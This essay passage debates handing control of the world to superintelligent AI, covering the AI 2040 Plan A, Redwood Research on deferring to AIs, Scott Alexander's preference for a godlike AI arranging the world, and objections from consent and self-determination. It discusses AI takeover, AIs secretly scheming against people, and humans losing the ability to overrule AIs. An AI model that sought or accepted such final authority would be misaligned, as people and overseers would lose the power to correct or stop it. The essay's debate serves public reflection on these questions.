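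AI 2040 argues that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and that these companies have no adequate plan for controlling it. Even if one company controlled it, a handful of people, or perhaps one person, would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Some of their options would amount to taking over the world. AI 2040 therefore objects to a few people deciding everyone's future, even if the technology works as its makers intend.

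The delay doesn't keep humans in charge for good. In the discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one of its authors writes that by the time of the epilogue "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". The author thinks the AIs might by then be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems, but admits that making them that good may be very difficult.

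*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says handing off could involve AIs doing almost all the work of building better AIs, dealing with other dangers and making the strategic decisions. Redwood would hand off only to AIs slightly above the minimum ability the job requires, and only if they were not secretly scheming against us. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a similar threshold, at which AIs can automate both AI research and safety work, but calls the roadmap's reasons for stopping there "pretty fuzzy". This gap is serious because the threshold determines when humans would give up final authority.

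Until then, humans keep a large role. Governments negotiate and enforce the deal, outsiders can see what the companies are doing, and many people have years to work with AIs of roughly human ability. Afterwards, people keep their lives and a good deal of property. The forum discussion describes an epilogue in which everyone gets a share of outer space, about a ten-billionth of everything humanity could ever reach. People may use their shares more or less as they like, but slavery and torture are forbidden.

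This is disempowerment rather than replacement, because the human species continues. But people who can no longer overrule the AIs survive only as long as the AIs want them to. If the tests before the handover missed a problem, Plan A could still end in replacement, and nobody could stop it.

### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander, who helped present Plan A, defended it in October 2026 in an open letter to Steven Pinker, a psychologist who doubts that a superintelligence would want to kill everyone. Torres quotes a passage in which Alexander contrasts two visions. One is to give scientists the time and resources to make AI safe and then "enter the future with confidence". The other is to ban smarter-than-human AI for ever, which Alexander thinks would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

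This argument is more convincing about the early grave than about childhood. Humanity faces nuclear weapons and engineered diseases with or without superintelligence, and very capable AIs might help it survive them. But children live comfortably while somebody wiser makes the important decisions, which describes life after a handover at least as well as life under a ban.

In another essay, Alexander describes several forms that a handover might take. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Teslo understands Alexander to favour the last. On this reading, if we had built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and arrange the world as it saw fit.

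The reasoning seems to be that if the AI is wiser and better than we are, any limit we set replaces its judgement with our worse one. A patient who trusts her surgeon doesn't tell him where to cut, but she chose him and can leave the hospital if she changes her mind. It is also unclear who "our" refers to in "our own satisfaction". If Alexander means the engineers who ran the tests, they would be deciding for eight billion people. If he means everyone, he needs a way for everyone to decide, and for those who aren't satisfied to say no.

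### The objection from self-determination

Teslo objects to handover even when it goes well, because humanity would become "the comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation that somebody else controlled. Teslo cannot see what democracy would mean in such a world or at what point most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. No one has satisfactorily explained how people would still be useful to one another once machines did all the work.

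Zhou (2026) shares the feeling in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* and lists some recent moments that provoked it, including Alexander's suggestion, Musk's remark about the bootloader and a talk whose slides an AI had obviously written. A friend had also used an AI to set a world record in optimising a computer-assisted run through *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run. None of this harmed anyone, but setting a record by typing requests for a couple of days is different from being good at a game, and a whole civilisation might have achievements of the same kind.

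A defender of handover can reply that most people have little influence over the world now. A farm worker in Bihar has never had a say in American AI policy, and might reasonably swap a distant government for a kind and competent machine. Self-determination may seem less important to people who have never had much of it. Yet people in many colonies wanted independence even when they expected worse government for a time, and people who have never had a vote are often the most eager to get one.

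Torres adds that supporters of Plan A haven't thought hard enough about how a world run by humans would turn into one run by AIs. Billions of people would have to accept the change. Those who refused would have to be persuaded, bought off or overruled, and overruling them by force would fit poorly with a government meant to be benevolent. Torres does not recommend any resistance beyond debate and persuasion.

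Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that handover is "deeply unwanted" but thinks the proposed alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI at all. He says companies talk about doing something democratic and hope that wiser AIs will help them work out what. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has denied that he or his company supports handover. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing suggests otherwise and that other leaders of the company have been much more explicit.

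If Mowshowitz is right, people who want both superintelligence and lasting human control may have to give up one of them, but that would not give developers the right to choose for everyone else.

### The argument from consent

According to the argument from consent, nobody may make an irreversible decision about how everyone will live, or whether humanity will continue, without authority from the people it affects. AI developers have no such authority, so they may not hand the world to AIs, even good ones, let alone replace humanity.

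If a company's project has a one per cent chance of killing everyone, the company cannot fairly take that risk on everyone's behalf merely because it has the money. The expected number of deaths is 83 million, about as many as in the Second World War. Drivers also impose a slight risk on pedestrians without asking them, but a legislature made the traffic laws, most pedestrians benefit from roads, and the worst a driver can do is kill a few people.

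A government has more right to decide than a company does, but Plan A depends mainly on the governments of the United States and China. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's population, and the Chinese public can't vote its leaders out. Their deal would still be much better than a secret decision by a few executives. Other countries could see the research and some could have companies of their own, which gives them some bargaining power but no vote on whether to hand over the future at the end.

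Suppose instead that the whole world voted and 60 per cent of people chose handover. A bare majority does less to justify a decision the more final that decision is. Majorities routinely bind minorities, on taxes or on where to build an airport, and this is acceptable partly because the losers keep their basic rights and may win the next election. After a handover there might be no next election that mattered, and if humanity were replaced there would be no voters.

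Later generations can't vote on our decisions, but whatever we do will bind them. When the Scottish parliament voted itself out of existence in 1707, it decided a great deal for people not yet born, though their descendants were able to get a parliament back in 1999. A handover that future people could reverse would resemble that union, while an irreversible one would treat all later people as children who never become old enough to decide for themselves.

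Plan A's division of space may raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In the forum discussion, a reader asks what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to a religion for ever, and what would stop their neighbours from doing the same to show equal loyalty. Their children might then grow up among machines that were very good at preventing doubt. A defender replies that few people would do this and that beliefs would drift anyway over a billion years, but this would be little help to a child born in the first hundred years. A right to leave, which another reader suggests, would help more if children knew about it.

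Some supporters of AI utopias expect that people would agree if they understood what they were being offered. Torres finds this highly dubious. A more careful version of the idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One participant in the forum discussion reports a common worry that someone who had thought for a thousand years might have become so alien that we wouldn't accept their wishes as our own. The participant would instead ask what such a future self would do to help the present one.

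Even that is a guess about consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would probably agree, but not on a conscious patient who has just refused. Most of the people a handover would affect could say whether they agree if somebody asked them.

### Keeping a place without earning it

Another argument for consent is that people may defend their place in the world without proving that they are its best possible occupants. A couple can refuse to sell their house even if someone else would enjoy the garden more. Similarly, Daniel Faggella's worthy successor could be better than us in every way he lists and still have no right to replace us. The defence of "territoriality" against Sutton also makes no appeal to human superiority.

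One reply is that people now alive have no right to veto every change they dislike. Medieval scribes had no right to stop the printing press, and old people can't forbid the young to change the language. If everyone had a veto, little would change, and the first people to settle a place could keep it as it was forever. Banning superintelligence also imposes some people's decision on others, including those who badly want the medicines it might discover.

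Both claims can be true, just as the couple may stay in their house but can't forbid the neighbours to paint theirs purple. People may refuse to be replaced or to lose all say in their future without having a right to a world in which no new minds exist. This right to refuse protects people best when there is a definite act to refuse. It protects them less well against the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because no single purchase of an AI system removes anyone's influence. To prevent that loss, governments would have to regulate many small decisions that each look harmless.

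### Whether voluntary childlessness escapes the objection

Peaceful replacement would escape the objection from consent if everyone freely decided to have no children and successors took over after the last human died of old age, though these conditions are demanding. Nobody would have imposed anything on anyone, and people who were never conceived have no vote that could be ignored.

The agreement would have to be unanimous, because a majority can't give up other people's chance to have children. It would also have to last. Today's ten-year-olds can't consent for themselves, so adults would have to keep the choice open until they had grown up. Those who changed their minds at thirty would need to be able to act on it. In this respect childlessness is safer than a handover, because it would become final only gradually, and humanity could change course for as long as some people could still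 have children.

People would also have to make up their own minds, without very persuasive AIs telling them for twenty years that parenthood is selfish. Even then, anyone who shares Johann Frick's view of humanity's value could think the decision was a terrible mistake, although it wronged nobody. An act can be unwise even when consent makes it permissible between the people who agree to it.

### Why waiting has an advantage, and what it costs

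People who wait can still hand over power later, but they may be unable to take it back once they do. If they expect to learn something in the meantime, such as how to detect an AI that is only pretending to be kind, waiting has value even if handover turns out to be right. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as about ten years of slower and more open development, partly to gain time for making AI safe.

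But waiting also costs lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a friendly superintelligence would have prevented every one of those deaths. A ten-year delay would then cost 600 million lives. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than

600 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 7%

Teslo says that many people in San Francisco put the probability of human extinction at 10 per cent or higher. If the probability is 10 per cent, a decade's delay would have to remove nearly three quarters of the danger to be worthwhile, compared with about a quarter if the probability is 30 per cent.

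The delay would probably do much less harm than this calculation suggests. Plan A slows the last step without stopping the progress before it. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports Kokotajlo's view that GDP might double every year even during the slowdown, so much of the medical benefit could arrive without superintelligence. The calculation also leaves out everyone who might live later. Anyone who cares about those people has a stronger reason to avoid extinction and much less reason to object to a ten-year wait.

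Delay could also make the danger worse. A country might build superintelligence in secret, or a deal might collapse at a bad moment. One contributor to the forum discussion considers a plan that freezes AI but lets chip factories keep growing. When the freeze ended, there would be far more computing power, and AI might improve much faster than if nobody had waited. The contributor suggests making fewer chips and banning research into better ones. That would make a long pause more likely, but also more expensive and harder to persuade voters to accept.

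Some of the safeguards are irreversible too. Another reader points out that once all AI research is public, nobody can make it secret again, which matters if someone discovers a cheap way to make existing AIs dangerous. This reader prefers plans that people can amend as they learn. By that standard, a pause that governments renew every few years is better than a permanent ban or a permanent handover, as long as they keep renewing it.

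### What people say they want

Torres writes that approximately 8.3 billion people live on Earth and that approximately 8.3 billion of them don't want a superintelligence, or any other digital posthumans, to take over. For that to be literally true, fewer than about 50 million people, or 0.6 per cent of humanity, could want it.

Many Americans do oppose the technology. For *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis and colleagues surveyed 3,500 of them in waves that ended in 2023. In that year, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. The second figure is striking because most successionists hope for conscious machines. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to build superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought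 superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5 per cent favoured the existing course of fast development with little regulation.

Clear majorities oppose building superintelligence now, but they are far from unanimous. The results also come from one country, and the questions are about building AI, not handing over to it. Someone who wants superintelligence only after a proof of safety might later accept Plan A. Someone else might be happy for companies to build it but horrified by the idea of obeying it. Connor Williams calls handover "extremely unpopular" with the public, which fits these results. Torres is probably right that most people would reject handover, but "approximately 8.3 billion" is a rhetorical exaggeration.

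Supporters of handover are easier to find near the AI industry. Connor Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it, with a higher share inside the AI companies. This is one observer's estimate of a small community, and people can support handover without wanting humanity to end.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly collect forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question combines extinction and disempowerment, which are very different futures. It also doesn't measure what the researchers want, since a person can dread an outcome they think is likely.

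*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports older experiments on how people feel about extinction itself. British and American participants compared three outcomes much like Derek Parfit's: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most agreed that extinction was the worst, but only about 23 per cent judged the difference between the two catastrophes to be greater than the difference between the smaller catastrophe and no catastrophe. Most participants therefore did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that humanity could recover from.

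The answers depended heavily on the details. About 47 per cent of participants found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, and about 77 per cent did when they learned that survivors would go on to a very long and much happier future. So people seem to think mostly about the victims until someone points out the future that extinction would prevent.

The last result shows that people care how good the future is, which might encourage a successionist, but the happy future in that experiment belonged to human beings. Nobody asked the participants whether happy machines would do as well. The sterilisation result is closer to peaceful replacement, but the alternative there was also human recovery, not a world of successors.

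### Two humanist answers

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV and the journalist Sigal Samuel each defended human beings against the prospect of being replaced, on very different grounds. Leo did so in his first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching. LaPresse (2026) quotes its call to safeguard the "magnificent humanity" that God has given us and revealed in its fullness in Christ, "which no machine will ever be able to replace in its splendour".

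Commbox's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* summarises the encyclical's attack on transhumanism and posthumanism. Leo thinks both mistake human limits for defects, when those limits are part of what we are. A critic will ask which limits he means, since the church runs hospitals and nobody considers a disease like tuberculosis essential to being human. Ageing and death are harder cases, and people who would like to live for three hundred years may not agree that they misunderstand themselves.

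Leo's remarks about power don't depend on any view of ageing, and an atheist can accept them. He rejects the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", and he says that giving AI better morals won't suffice if only a few people choose them. Opus Dei's *"Magnifica Humanitas," Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical* (2026) quotes his description of most people "watching and waiting" while a few compete to control new technologies. These objections apply to Alexander's godlike AI as well as to a badly made one, because a few people would have decided what counted as good. The Catholic Church doesn't settle its own moral teaching by a vote either, but people can leave the Church.

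Samuel, who questioned Sutton's appeal to the universe, offers a pluralist humanism with no religious basis. She allows that new kinds of minds might exist and be valuable in their own way, but denies that we have a duty to create them or to give way to them if they arrive. This answers Derek Shiller more directly than the encyclical does, because Samuel accepts that artificial lives could be good and rejects only the inference that we should therefore go extinct.

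Leo and Samuel would probably agree about a company that tried to force a successor on the world, but they might disagree about a generation that unanimously chose to leave the Earth to machines. If humanity is a gift for us to look after, as Leo believes, we are not free to give it away even if everyone agrees. Samuel, as a pluralist, holds that we don't have to give way to a successor, which leaves open whether we may choose to.
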